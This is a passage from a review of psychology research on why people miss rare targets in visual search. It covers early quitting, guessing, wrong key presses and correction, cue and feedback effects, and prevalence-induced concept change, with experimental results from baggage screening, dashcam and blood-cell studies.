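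Looking times help to show what happens once the eyes reach an object. Peltier and Becker found that, when targets were rare, volunteers looked more briefly at harmless objects and longer at targets. A starting point closer to "harmless" would produce both differences. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) suggested that a timer limits how long people spend on each object, and Becker and colleagues mention the possibility that this timer runs faster at low prevalence, leaving too little time to recognize some targets. But a faster timer should also shorten looks at targets, so the longer looks fit the biased starting point better.

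However, comparisons of looking times can mislead. Godwin and colleagues explain that fixations (the pauses between eye movements) tend to lengthen as a search goes on. If people quit sooner in one condition, their average fixation will probably be shorter even if they judge objects the same way. That might explain the shorter looks at harmless objects, but not the longer looks at targets.

In a 2015 experiment described in the same review, Hayward Godwin and four other researchers largely avoided the problem of early quitting. Volunteers looked for T shapes of two colours among L shapes. One colour of T appeared on 45% of trials and the other on 5%, so half of all trials contained a target. Because a searcher doesn't know in advance which T a picture contains, a general tendency to give up early should affect both colours. To account for longer fixations, the team also compared looking times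 separately for short and long searches.

Godwin's volunteers missed the rare T more often, partly because they were less likely to look at it and partly because they failed to recognise it when they did. In 2015 Godwin's team attributed the effect mainly to failures of recognition. This is consistent with Peltier and Becker's result, because targets of any kind were rare in their experiment and volunteers had good reason to expect none, while half of Godwin's trials contained a target.

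### Searches that cannot end early

Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect*, asked whether people miss rare targets because of a bias in perception or because of something later, such as stopping too soon. They used an ordinary search, in which they tracked volunteers' eye movements, and two versions of rapid serial visual presentation, in which pictures appear in quick succession and the viewer cannot end the sequence.

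In the ordinary search, volunteers often looked directly at a rare target and then answered that there was none. In the rapid sequences, where every picture appeared automatically, they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Peltier and Becker also found this effect in a rapid sequence. The low-prevalence effect can therefore occur even when people cannot end the search early.

The rapid tasks do not measure how much early quitting contributes to misses when people can choose when to stop. They may also exaggerate recognition failures, because viewers cannot look again at a picture they are unsure about. A radiologist can re-examine a suspicious shadow, but can also close the image before noticing it.

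### Guessing after an unsuccessful search

Under the multiple-decision model, a searcher who reaches the quitting threshold without finding a target always answers "no target", so all false alarms would come from mistaking a harmless object for a target. But a searcher who has found nothing might still answer "target", reasoning that most pictures contain one and that they probably overlooked it.

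*Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) describes an experiment in which volunteers could click on the target or, if they had not seen it, press a button to report that one was present. They used the button more often in difficult searches and when prevalence was high. Some of their "target" answers were therefore based on expectation rather than on finding the target.

The two researchers who reported the 76% figure later controlled how much of a picture people could inspect before answering. They showed students 24 shapes, with a T present on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials. On a third of trials the picture vanished after five fixations, on another third after ten, and on the rest the students could search as long as they wanted. False alarms became more common as prevalence rose and less common as the students saw more of the picture. The second result suggests that the students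 weren't merely mistaking other shapes for a T, since seeing more shapes should then have led to more false alarms.

The researchers compared the guesses with a simple benchmark, the prevalence multiplied by the share of objects the student had not yet inspected. With a prevalence of 90% and half the objects left, the benchmark is 45%. The students' guesses followed the benchmark's general pattern but were consistently less frequent than it predicted. The researchers suggested that people inspect the most likely objects first, which would make them more confident after a short search than the benchmark implies.

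The benchmark is too low at high prevalence because it does not exclude pictures in which the target has already been found. If 90 out of 100 pictures contain a target, someone who inspects a random half of the objects in each picture, and recognises any target among them, finds 45 targets. Of the 55 pictures in which they have found nothing, 45 contain a target, or 82%. The students were therefore even more reluctant to guess "target" than the comparison suggests, unless their early choices of where to look were very good. At 10% prevalence the correction hardly matters, because the benchmark is about 5% with or without it.

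Guessing makes the evidence for a stricter criterion harder to interpret. The false alarms at 98% prevalence could include guesses as well as objects mistaken for targets, and false alarms could fall at low prevalence partly because searchers guess less. Lucky guesses also count as hits, so if searchers guess more when targets are common, some of the extra hits are targets they never saw, and the low-prevalence effect looks larger than the real difference in what people notice.

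Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools at 50% prevalence, volunteers raised false alarms on only 0.7% of pictures without a tool. If they guessed equally often after missing a tool, guesses added less than one percentage point to their hit rate, but the miss rate rose by 21 points when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Guessing matters more in difficult searches and in those that end before the searcher is ready.

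### Moving displays

Sonar operators and people monitoring surveillance video watch continuously and respond only when they notice a target. They don't have to decide when to stop searching one image and move to the next. If early quitting causes most misses of rare targets, the low-prevalence effect should be much smaller in these tasks.

Becker and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 193 online volunteers. In the moving version, 24 shapes were drifting across the screen at any time, each taking about six seconds to cross, and volunteers pressed a key when they saw the target. The researchers divided the 24-minute task into six-second periods for analysis. Targets appeared in 10% of the periods for some volunteers and 40% for others. In the still version, each display stayed up for six seconds even if the volunteer answered sooner.

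Across both versions, volunteers detected 48.4% of targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%. They detected fewer targets when the shapes moved, but the effect of prevalence did not differ significantly between moving and still displays (p = 0.68). A second experiment used two kinds of target, one appearing in 40% of displays or periods and the other in 10%. Volunteers detected 41.4% of the common kind and 36.8% of the rare kind, and the size of the effect again did not differ significantly between moving and still displays.

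Becker and colleagues argue that the activation threshold explains these results better than a decision to quit. In a still picture, a higher threshold means that fewer objects get a closer look, so the search ends sooner. A moving display has no search to end, but the threshold could still determine which objects get attention. Maps of where volunteers detected targets suggest that they mostly watched an area near the upper middle of the screen and waited for shapes to drift through it. If rarity raised the threshold, they would scrutinize fewer of those shapes.

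The experiments show that people miss rare targets in moving displays, but they are weak evidence that the effect is equally large there. The effect was only about five percentage points to begin with. If early quitting caused three quarters of it, as Peltier and Becker's eye tracking might suggest, removing the chance to quit should have reduced it by about four points. The published statistics for the first experiment imply a standard error of about four points for that comparison, so such a reduction could easily have gone undetected.

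The researchers also did not measure the activation threshold. Without eye tracking, they could not tell whether volunteers ignored the missed targets or inspected and rejected them, and they acknowledge that some people may have "quit" by looking away from the screen. The result with two kinds of target is also difficult to explain by a single threshold, because the same threshold would apply to both. The rare kind would need to produce less activation, perhaps because volunteers had the common one more firmly in mind, or volunteers would need to judge it by a stricter standard once they looked at it.

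Other studies of continuous search have found mixed results. Becker and colleagues describe one by Muhl-Richardson's team in which objects gradually changed colour while staying in place, and prevalence had no detectable effect on accuracy. The objects spent little time as targets even in the higher-prevalence condition, which may have hidden an effect. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan used a similar display and found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, with no corresponding change in false alarms. They suggest that people guess less when they do not have to answer about each picture, which would fit the evidence on guessing. But if people were also judging each object more strictly, false alarms should still have fallen somewhat, unless they were already too rare for a fall to show.

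### Searching by hand

In the experiments so far, everything the searcher needed to see was already visible on the screen. But a forensic officer searching a room has to open drawers and turn things over. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, studied a simple version of such a search with virtual cubes. Each face of a cube carried an L or a T, and volunteers rotated the cubes with a cursor to look for the T. The T appeared on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for another. Each trial had four cubes in the first experiment and eight in the second, and volunteers received no feedback on their answers after the practice trials.

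Volunteers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they did not search less thoroughly. The researchers had expected them to leave more faces unchecked. On trials without a target, both groups exposed about 95% of the faces, turned the cubes at about the same speed and took about as long to answer. For answering time, the data were at least nine times more probable if prevalence had no effect than if it had one. The ratio was about four for both the share of faces exposed and the turning speed, so that evidence is weaker.

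The target had been in view in 92% of the misses in the low-prevalence group and 96% of those in the high-prevalence group. Dewis and colleagues think volunteers had probably become stricter about accepting a shape as the target, as in ordinary visual search. They also suggest that handling the cubes left less attention for looking at them, which could help explain why both groups missed many targets.

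They did not track eye movements, however. They counted a face as exposed once it had been on the screen for a quarter of a second, and several faces were visible at once, so a volunteer could turn every cube all the way round without looking at every letter. Some of the misses could therefore be search errors that eye tracking would have revealed, even though the volunteer had not stopped turning the cubes early. Others could have occurred while the volunteer's mind was wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue is the main cause of misses for rare targets in visual search, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

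The evidence on rare targets is also limited. Each volunteer in the low-prevalence group had a target to find on only about 12 of 120 trials, so the whole group had fewer than 300 targets in each experiment. The cubes were also easier to keep track of than the contents of a cluttered room. Dewis and colleagues expect people to search less thoroughly in messier surroundings, where it is harder to remember what they have already checked.

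## Pressing the wrong key

A searcher can also find the target and still answer "no target". At 2% prevalence, 49 of every 50 correct answers are "no", and the searcher presses the same key for all of them. After a few hundred presses, the response takes hardly any thought, and the finger may start to move before the searcher has finished looking. Psychologists call such a response prepotent, meaning it will go ahead unless the person stops it.

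Whether a searcher can stop a habitual "no" keypress depends on timing. Suppose a volunteer's finger takes a tenth of a second to reach the "no" key, and she recognises a hammer while it is moving. If she needs a fifth of a second to stop a movement, she will press the key anyway, and the computer will record a miss as if she had never seen the hammer. Researchers call these misses response-execution errors, a term that also covers cases where the searcher notices the target just after pressing the key. When half of the pictures contain a tool, she uses both keys equally often and has no such habit to overcome.

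Searchers usually know when they have pressed the wrong key, so they should be able to correct the error if they can take back an answer.

### A key for reversing the last answer

Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults at Duke University to search 1,400 pictures each for tools. Each picture held 3, 6, 12 or 18 blurred grey objects, such as toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and sometimes one of them was a tool. Each volunteer searched 200 pictures at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, and half did so in the reverse order. The session lasted about 80 minutes. The researchers asked the volunteers to treat the task like airport security, told them how common tools would be, and warned them not to slip into answering "no" automatically.

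Ten of the volunteers could press Escape to reverse their last answer if they realised it was wrong. They had to do this during the next picture, when they could no longer see the earlier one. The other ten could not change their answers.

| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections | Share of misses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
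| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 63% |

In the group without the key, the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher at 2% prevalence than at 50%. In the group with the key, it was only six points higher once corrections were counted, and prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.226). The effect of prevalence differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.015).

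With only ten people in each group, the volunteers with the key might just have been better searchers. Or they might have answered more carelessly because they could undo their mistakes, and so made more errors to correct. Both possibilities are less likely because their miss rates before corrections were close to the other group's.

The volunteers also seem to have known which answers were wrong. Of their corrections, 94.4% fixed a miss. Their false-alarm rate in the 2% block was 0.03%, or about three wrong answers in 9,800 pictures. Reversing "no" answers on a vague suspicion would have turned many correct answers into false alarms, because nearly every picture in that block was free of tools.

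Response times in the group without the key support the same conclusion. After missing a rare tool, these volunteers answered the next picture an average of 161 milliseconds more slowly than they had answered the picture before the tool. Nobody had told them about the misses, so they must have noticed some themselves. The average doesn't show how many, because it could come from a pause of about a third of a second after half of the misses or a shorter pause after all of them.

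Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers, and that the usual rise in misses with rare targets comes largely from errors of action rather than perception. They recommended letting searchers fix mistakes at once in any fast search for rare targets, for instance by rewinding the baggage belt. They also suggested that researchers studying other causes of misses could safely make targets common, which would save thousands of trials. They did not think hasty key presses explained misses in radiology, where people spend much longer on each image.

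### What the corrections leave unexplained

The data better support the weaker conclusion that correction helps a great deal but may not eliminate the effect. Corrections removed about two thirds of the rise in the miss rate, 13 of 19 points, but the rate was still two and a half times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Each volunteer had only 20 rare tools to find in the 2% block, so the 10% miss rate there comes from about 20 missed tools across the whole group. An experiment that small cannot distinguish a moderate remaining effect from none.

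Volunteers who could take back their answers still seem to have become stricter about saying "target" when tools were rare. Their false alarms fell from 0.80% at 50% prevalence to 0.03% at 2%, or from about eight in 1,000 pictures without a tool to three in 9,800. Combined with the corrected miss rates in the usual formulas, these figures give a criterion (c) of 0.3 at 50% prevalence and 1.1 at 2%. One or two people could have made most of the eight false alarms, so this is only a hint, but it fits the criterion shift found in many other experiments.

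It is also unclear what the volunteers knew when they pressed the key. Fleck and Mitroff mention two possibilities. A volunteer may have been unable to hold back the habitual "no", or may have recognised the tool from a lingering impression of the picture after it had disappeared. In the second case she pressed the key she meant to press, and her mistake was to end the search too soon, which is hard to distinguish from having a low quitting threshold. The 2005 explanation was that people abandon a search in less time than they need to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff amended this only slightly, proposing that people abandon it in less time than they need to respond to one. Volunteers could use the correction key to fix either kind of mistake, so the experiment cannot show which kind they made.

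### Making people wait

If searchers miss targets because they press "no" a fraction of a second before recognizing them, waiting a little longer should help them find those targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested this in their 2007 baggage experiments. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, a conference abstract from Wolfe's group, describes the method. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in virtual bags of 3 to 18 objects, assembled from real X-ray images. Under ordinary conditions they missed 18% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%. In another condition, they received a "speeding ticket" warning whenever their "no" answers became too fast compared with their usual time to say "yes".

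The warnings slowed the "no" answers by about 700 milliseconds but did not fix the misses. In the hammer example, the volunteer recognises the tool only 100 to 200 milliseconds too late. If the volunteers had already seen most of the weapons they missed, the longer delay should have given them ample time to press the right key.

Fleck and Mitroff, who knew of this result before its publication, offered three reasons to doubt it. The volunteers had to keep track of their own speed while searching, and this second task may have cancelled the benefit of the extra time. They may also have avoided the warnings by waiting before they began to search, which would delay their answers without giving them more time to search. Finally, the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "no".

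The suggestion that volunteers started late is plausible, and eye tracking could test it. The argument about habit is weaker. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers corrected most of their rare misses soon after making them, which suggests that they needed little extra time to realise what they had seen. If 700 milliseconds is not enough, it is hard to say what delay would count against the explanation. But the speeding tickets do not rule out key-press errors either. Many misses remained in a difficult search when people were slowed down in this way, and those misses could have had several causes.

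Wolfe and Van Wert found that "yes" answers did not speed up at 98% prevalence, which also counts against an automatic key press. But in the summary that Schneier reprinted, they accepted that people may make more motor errors when targets are rare, while arguing that haste was not the main cause of misses.

### Correction in a harder search

Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe answered Fleck and Mitroff more directly in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). Volunteers searched realistic X-ray images of baggage and could correct their answers. They still missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare.

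The two results are compatible. Fleck and Mitroff used separate pictures of objects on a white background, and people usually recognise an isolated hammer at a glance. X-rayed objects overlap, and a knife seen edge-on may be only a thin dark line among cables and zips. A screener who has passed over the line, or never looked at it, does not know there is anything to correct, so an undo key does not help.

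People deciding whether two photographs show the same person miss mismatches more often when 10% of the pairs are mismatched than when half are. The difference persists when they can correct their answers or take a second look. A pair of faces requires little searching, so the difficulty is probably in judging whether they match.

Researchers have since tended to treat the effect as more persistent than Fleck and Mitroff hoped. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites the 2009 experiments as part of the evidence that the effect is difficult to reduce.

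### Simple shapes and extra keys

Baggage differs from Fleck and Mitroff's pictures in many ways, so comparing the two cannot show whether difficulty is what matters. Anina Rich, Melina Kunar and colleagues used much plainer displays in *Why do we miss rare targets?* (2008). Their hard search was for a T among Ls, which people have to inspect more or less one by one. Their easy search was for a horizontal line among vertical ones, which stands out almost at once however many vertical lines surround it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives this as an example of an efficient search.

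The volunteers missed a larger share of targets when they were rare, in both searches. Quitting early doesn't easily explain the misses in the easy search, which takes hardly any time. Rich and colleagues attributed those misses to response errors, and the misses among the Ls to ending the search too soon.

They then made volunteers wait for a minimum time before answering. The low-prevalence effect disappeared in the search for the horizontal line but remained in the search for the T. This is better evidence than the speeding tickets alone, because the same remedy worked in one task and failed in the other. A forced delay can evidently prevent wrong key presses when the target is obvious, but it doesn't help a searcher who has stopped looking for a less obvious one.

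In a final experiment, Rich and colleagues removed the "no" answer. Every display contained a target, and the volunteers reported which way it was turned. They made more errors on the rare orientation when there were two possible orientations, each with its own key, but not when there were four. If one orientation appears on 2% of trials and there are only two keys, the other key is correct on 98% of trials. With four keys, each of the other three can be correct on about a third of trials, so pressing any one of them doesn't become a habit.

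Because a target was always present, the volunteers never had to decide whether to give up searching. The errors with two keys therefore show that rarity can affect answers even without that decision. Some of those errors may have been errors of judgement rather than slips of the finger. Someone choosing among four orientations has to examine the target more closely than someone choosing between two, and closer examination would also reduce errors of judgement.

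Taking away the "no" key in an ordinary search removes only part of the prevalence effect. When students looking for a T among Ls pressed a key only if they found one, the gap in misses between 5% and 50% prevalence was about half as large as for students with two keys. This reduction overstates what the habit of pressing "no" contributes, because removing the key also prevented students from using it to end a search early.

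### How many misses are wrong key presses?

Fleck and Mitroff's evidence supports the claim that wrong key presses, including those a searcher notices just too late, account for most of the rise in misses when the search is fast and the objects are easy to recognise. Their critics' evidence suggests that the effect persists even when responses are corrected or delayed, if the target is hard to find or identify. The experiments on both sides are small and differ in their images, prevalences and instructions, so they don't show exactly how the share of misses caused by key-press errors falls as a search becomes harder.

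Eye tracking gives a rough upper limit on the share of misses caused by wrong key presses in one hard search. At 10% prevalence, Peltier and Becker's volunteers had looked at the target in only 24% of their misses. If people must look at a target to recognise it, wrong key presses can explain no more than that 24%. The limit is not strict, because people sometimes recognise an object from the corner of the eye. The true share could also be well below 24%, since that figure includes every target the volunteers looked at and judged harmless. By comparison, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers corrected 47% of their misses at the same prevalence.

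Eye tracking cannot distinguish these two kinds of error, so slips of the finger could account for some of the misses in which Hout and colleagues recorded volunteers looking straight at a rare target. They also found the low-prevalence effect when they showed pictures in rapid sequences. That result is more informative, because viewers could not shorten a sequence and so had little reason to rush. Viewers could still have pressed "no" out of habit, but without the time pressure that Fleck and Mitroff's explanation relies on.

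Airport screening is fast, like Fleck and Mitroff's task, so screeners can give a habitual answer before they recognize a weapon. But the images resemble Van Wert's, because the bags are cluttered and the weapons may be disguised. Fleck and Mitroff called the link between their task and baggage screening tenuous. To measure how many weapons screeners notice too late, an airport would need to record how often they call back a bag they have just cleared, and compare this with the number of weapons they never notice.

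## How searchers learn that targets are rare

A searcher needs some idea of how common targets are to become stricter or give up sooner when they are rare. A single image does not provide this, but a baggage screener might judge it from the last few bags, from months at the machine or from what a supervisor says. These sources mostly agree in ordinary work, so researchers have to create situations where they conflict to find out which of them matters.

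### The last few trials or a longer history

Wolfe and Van Wert made a first estimate of how many trials people use to judge prevalence. Volunteers in their experiment met every level of prevalence twice, once as it fell and once as it rose. Their miss rates, their criterion and the time they took to answer "no" differed between the two because all three lagged behind the change in prevalence. From the size of the lag, Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people compute prevalence over about four dozen trials.

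In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) tested whether prevalence over short stretches of trials affects search. Fifteen novices searched X-rayed bags for guns and knives in blocks of 300 trials, with weapons in 6%, 50% or 94% of the bags. Nobody told them the prevalence, but they received feedback after every answer, and their estimates afterwards averaged 7%, 55% and 92%. They missed 15% of the weapons at 6% prevalence, 6% at 50% and 2% at 94%.

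The researchers then sorted the trials by how many of the ten preceding bags had held a weapon. In a block at 50% prevalence, some runs of ten contain three weapons and others seven, by chance. The number of weapons in the preceding ten bags had no reliable effect on how long people searched before saying "no", and neither did the number in the preceding 5, 7 or 20.

A larger set of data did show a small effect of recent trials. Twenty people searched for a T among Ls for 600 trials each, and took about 2.8 milliseconds longer to say "no" for every percentage point of prevalence in the last ten trials. They searched about 110 milliseconds longer after seven targets in ten trials than after three. In the baggage experiment, "no" answers slowed from 1.2 seconds in the 6% block to 2.7 seconds in the 94% block, or about 17.5 milliseconds per percentage point. The last ten trials thus seem to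 have about a sixth of the influence of the whole block. If people gave equal weight to their last 48 trials, the last ten would have about a fifth of the influence, so the two estimates roughly agree. However, the comparison mixes two tasks. Ishibashi and colleagues also think it more plausible that each trial's influence fades gradually than that people average over a fixed number of trials.

### What searchers are told

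Ishibashi and colleagues describe experiments from 2010 in which Lau and Huang tested whether telling searchers how likely a target is changes how often they miss one. The background colour of each picture told volunteers whether the chance of a target was high (50%) or low (10%). In some blocks the colours were accurate, and in others they were unrelated to the real prevalence, which stayed constant. Volunteers searched for longer when the colour indicated a high chance of a target, but their miss rates followed the actual prevalence. Even in two further experiments in which the colours were always accurate, misses depended on the overall prevalence and not on the colour. Lau and Huang concluded that the effect depends on past experience rather than future prospects.

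Ishibashi and colleagues suspected that this went too far and ran their own test with baggage. A symbol before each bag indicated the chance of a weapon. In one block the symbols meant 50% or 6%, for an overall prevalence of 20%, and in another they meant 50% or 94%, for an overall prevalence of 80%. The 50% symbol was accurate in both blocks, so if people relied only on the symbols, they should have searched equally long after it in each block. If they ignored the symbols, their search times within a block should have been the same after either one.

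The results ruled out both possibilities. After the "50%" symbol, volunteers searched for longer in blocks where weapons were more common overall. Within a block, they gave up sooner after "6%" than after "50%", and searched longest after "94%". They understood the symbols reasonably well, estimating the chance of a weapon at 13% after "6%" and 46% after "50%". But the symbols had no reliable effect on misses. The only change in errors was a small drop in false alarms, from 2.4% to 1%, when the symbol indicated that a weapon was unlikely.

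Ishibashi and Kita (2014) later reported, in *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches*, that cues about the chance of a target did change how many targets people missed. The cue may need to state a very low prevalence to have this effect. Lau and Huang's lowest cue was 10%, but Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), reviewing this research in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, reported that a cue for very low prevalence, such as 3%, raised misses and lowered false alarms.

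In these experiments, the cue changed from one trial to the next, while the volunteer's experience accumulated over the whole block. A statement about the whole block does not compete with experience in this way. *Exaggerated prevalence effect with the explicit prevalence information* (Zhang and Houpt, 2020) compared stated prevalence with prevalence learned from experience. Volunteers looked for a symmetrical T among lopsided ones in blocks of 80 trials, with feedback after each answer. In some sessions the screen stated the prevalence before each block, and in others volunteers had to discover it. At 10% prevalence, volunteers who were told the figure had a stricter criterion than those who had to learn it. At 90%, they were more willing to say "target".

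Telling volunteers the prevalence made the prevalence effect larger. Much of the difference probably came from the start of each block, when uninformed volunteers did not yet know how common targets were. When Zhang and Houpt compared the first half of the informed blocks with the second half of the uninformed blocks, the gap at 10% was no longer clear. Being told at the start seems to have had much the same effect as 40 trials of experience, which is close to Wolfe and Van Wert's four dozen. However, the analysis included only 17 people, and they always did an uninformed session first.

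### Expecting a target and having just seen one

Searchers who often see targets come to expect them, and each sighting also refreshes their memory of what a target looks like. People find a target faster if they have just found a similar one. Rare targets might be harder to recognise simply because the searcher's memory of them is less fresh.

An experiment with 16 volunteers separated the effects of repetition and expectation. The volunteers searched for a coloured T in displays that alternated strictly between high prevalence (95%) and low prevalence (5%), so they could learn what to expect. In one condition the T was always the same colour, so every T found in a high-prevalence display was also practice for the low-prevalence ones. Volunteers still missed more targets in the low-prevalence displays, which must have been due to expectation. In the other condition the rare T had its own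 colour, which volunteers seldom saw, and the effect was larger. Once volunteers had looked at a target, their odds of reporting it were about eight times lower in low-prevalence displays when the rare T had its own colour, but less than three times lower when the colour was always the same.

The effect doubled on the analysis's logarithmic scale, which could mean that repetition and expectation contribute equally. But the different colours also made the two kinds of display easier to tell apart, which could have sharpened the volunteers' expectations. The result with one colour is more certain. It complicates the idea of a running average because prevalence was close to 50% over any 48 displays, yet volunteers behaved as though they kept a separate tally for each kind.

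Expectation can also affect what searchers report when no targets are repeated. In one experiment in *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search*, no targets appeared, but volunteers who received false feedback suggesting that targets were common reported them more often.

### Old expectations in a new search

Expectations from experience can persist after the facts have changed. Tai and colleagues studied this with 48 students who played firefighters in a virtual burning building. The students had to remove explosive cylinders and then rescue a trapped person. Each building held 25 cylinders, and the explosive ones differed from the rest only in width. Half of the students trained with about two explosive cylinders per building, and half with about six. Before the final test, the researchers truthfully told them to expect far fewer explosive cylinders, far more or a similar number.

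Among students tested with two dangerous cylinders, those who had trained with six removed more harmless ones than those who had trained with two. The students who had trained with six had heard that the test would have far fewer dangerous cylinders, but they still acted as if danger were common. Among students tested with six, the number of dangerous cylinders in training made no difference. An alarm and the threat of an explosion raised the students' reported stress but did not change this pattern.

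The experiment shows that a verbal correction may not undo what people have learned, but it is less informative about misses. The students missed few dangerous cylinders in any condition. Every building contained at least one, so they never searched a building and found nothing, and removing a harmless cylinder took only a little time. Each combination of training and test also had only 12 students.

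It is uncertain how much new experience searchers need to correct an old expectation. Tai and colleagues cite an experiment in which prevalence changed halfway through 600 trials. Volunteers' response times had adjusted once they had seen ten targets, whether the targets came close together or far apart. If adjustment depends on the number of targets seen, it will be slow where targets are rare. A radiologist who moved to a clinic with four cancers per 1,000 women would need to read about 2,500 mammograms to see ten cancers.

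### When a category widens

All of this suggests that people report fewer targets once they have learned that targets are rare. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported what looked like the reverse. In their main experiment, described in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), volunteers saw one dot at a time, in a shade on the range from purple to blue, and decided whether it was blue. At first half of the dots came from the bluer half of the range, but this share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, volunteers began to call some in-between shades blue.

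Levari's team called this prevalence-induced concept change and found it in other judgements too. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ethically doubtful proposals. The participants' criterion became more liberal, whereas in the low-prevalence effect it becomes more conservative. A baggage screener who behaved like these participants would grow more suspicious of hairdryers as guns became rarer, and would miss fewer guns.

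Levari's volunteers judged single objects, while most research on the low-prevalence effect involves searching among many. This may not explain the contradiction, because earlier studies of prolonged watching and pilot experiments in Wolfe's laboratory had found the effect with single objects as well. Lyu and colleagues noticed another difference: Levari's volunteers had never learned whether their answers were right.

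### Dots and shapes, with and without feedback

Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the results of 51 people. The dots came in 100 shades, and the researchers counted the bluer 50 as targets. Each dot appeared for half a second. Everyone completed 600 trials with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both parts, half of the first 200 dots were targets, but the share dropped without warning to 10% for the remaining 400.

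With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after blue dots became rarer, as in the low-prevalence effect. Without it, they called more dots blue, as Levari's volunteers had. Sensitivity (d′) stayed much the same in both parts, so people had shifted their criterion, in a direction that depended on feedback.

A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and volunteers had to pick out the rounded ones. Feedback again made them stricter when rounded shapes became rare. Without feedback, volunteers became more liberal if they had not yet done the part with feedback. Those who had done that part first kept the strict standard they had learned. The order mattered less with the dots, although people who had feedback first also carried over some of their strictness. Further experiments varied the colours, the texture and the number of response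 keys, but none of these changes reversed the effect.

With feedback, volunteers also rejected some dots and shapes at the far end of the range, which should have been unambiguous. A shift in where blue begins does not easily explain these errors. Wrong key presses are also an unlikely explanation, because they should have been just as common among people who started without feedback, and those people made fewer of these errors. Lyu and colleagues suggest that volunteers answered too hastily, but this is not fully convincing, because in the dot experiment answers sped up after the drop by nearly as much without feedback (27 milliseconds) as with it (31 milliseconds).

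### Watching one's errors or one's answers

Lyu and colleagues explain the two directions by what people can monitor. Everyone has a rough sense of how often they say "yes", but only people with feedback can track their mistakes. Suppose a volunteer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion judges 200 dots at 50% prevalence. She misses 16 of the 100 blue dots, calls 16 of the 100 others blue, and says "blue" 100 times in all. The table shows what can happen in the next 200 dots, of which only 20 are blue.

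| What she does at 10% prevalence | c | Misses (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | "Blue" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same criterion | 0 | 3 | 29 | 46 |
| Evens out her two kinds of error | 0.7 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Goes on saying "blue" half the time | −0.9 | 1 | 81 | 100 |

If she keeps her criterion and gets feedback, she will now learn of nine false alarms for every miss. She will seem to be calling too many dots blue, so she will require more evidence before saying "blue". By the time her misses and false alarms are equally frequent, her miss rate will have risen from 16% to nearly 40%. Without feedback, she can notice only that she says "blue" 46 times instead of 100. She may conclude that she has become too strict and relax her standard. The bottom row shows the result if she compensated completely, which real volunteers did not do.

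Other evidence fits the idea that searchers adjust to their errors. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), volunteers who received false reports of misses became more willing to say "target". But feedback also teaches people the prevalence, and someone who knows that targets are rare may become less willing to report one without keeping track of mistakes. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a person who makes as many misses as false alarms will also report targets exactly as often as they occur.

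### Road hazards, blood cells and faces

In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback often removes the shift towards a stricter criterion, but it seldom produces a clear shift the other way. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. Each feedback condition had a different group of 16 people.

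| Feedback | Misses at 50% | Misses at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after individual clips | 24% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the bottom row, neither change was statistically significant. Before each session, the researchers had told everyone whether hazards would be rare or frequent. A general warning that hazards would be rare was therefore not enough to produce a clear low-prevalence effect. It may, however, have prevented the opposite effect by stopping people from thinking they had become too strict.

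The middle row is a useful test of whether people monitor their errors, because these volunteers heard only about misses and so never received feedback that would make them stricter. At 50% prevalence, when they were told of misses often, their criterion was the most liberal of the three groups. At 4%, when they were rarely told of misses, it was close to that of people without feedback. We would expect this pattern if each reported miss makes people a little more willing to say "hazard". However, the comparison is between small, separate groups, and the volunteers could also partly infer from the messages how common hazards were.

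Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested a medical judgement. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The researchers showed images of single cells to 25 novices, after some training, and to 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback, both groups became stricter, the professionals less so. Without feedback, the average criterion hardly moved:

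| Group, without feedback | c at 50% | c at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who started without feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices who had feedback first | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Professionals who started without feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals who had feedback first | 0.55 | 0.51 |

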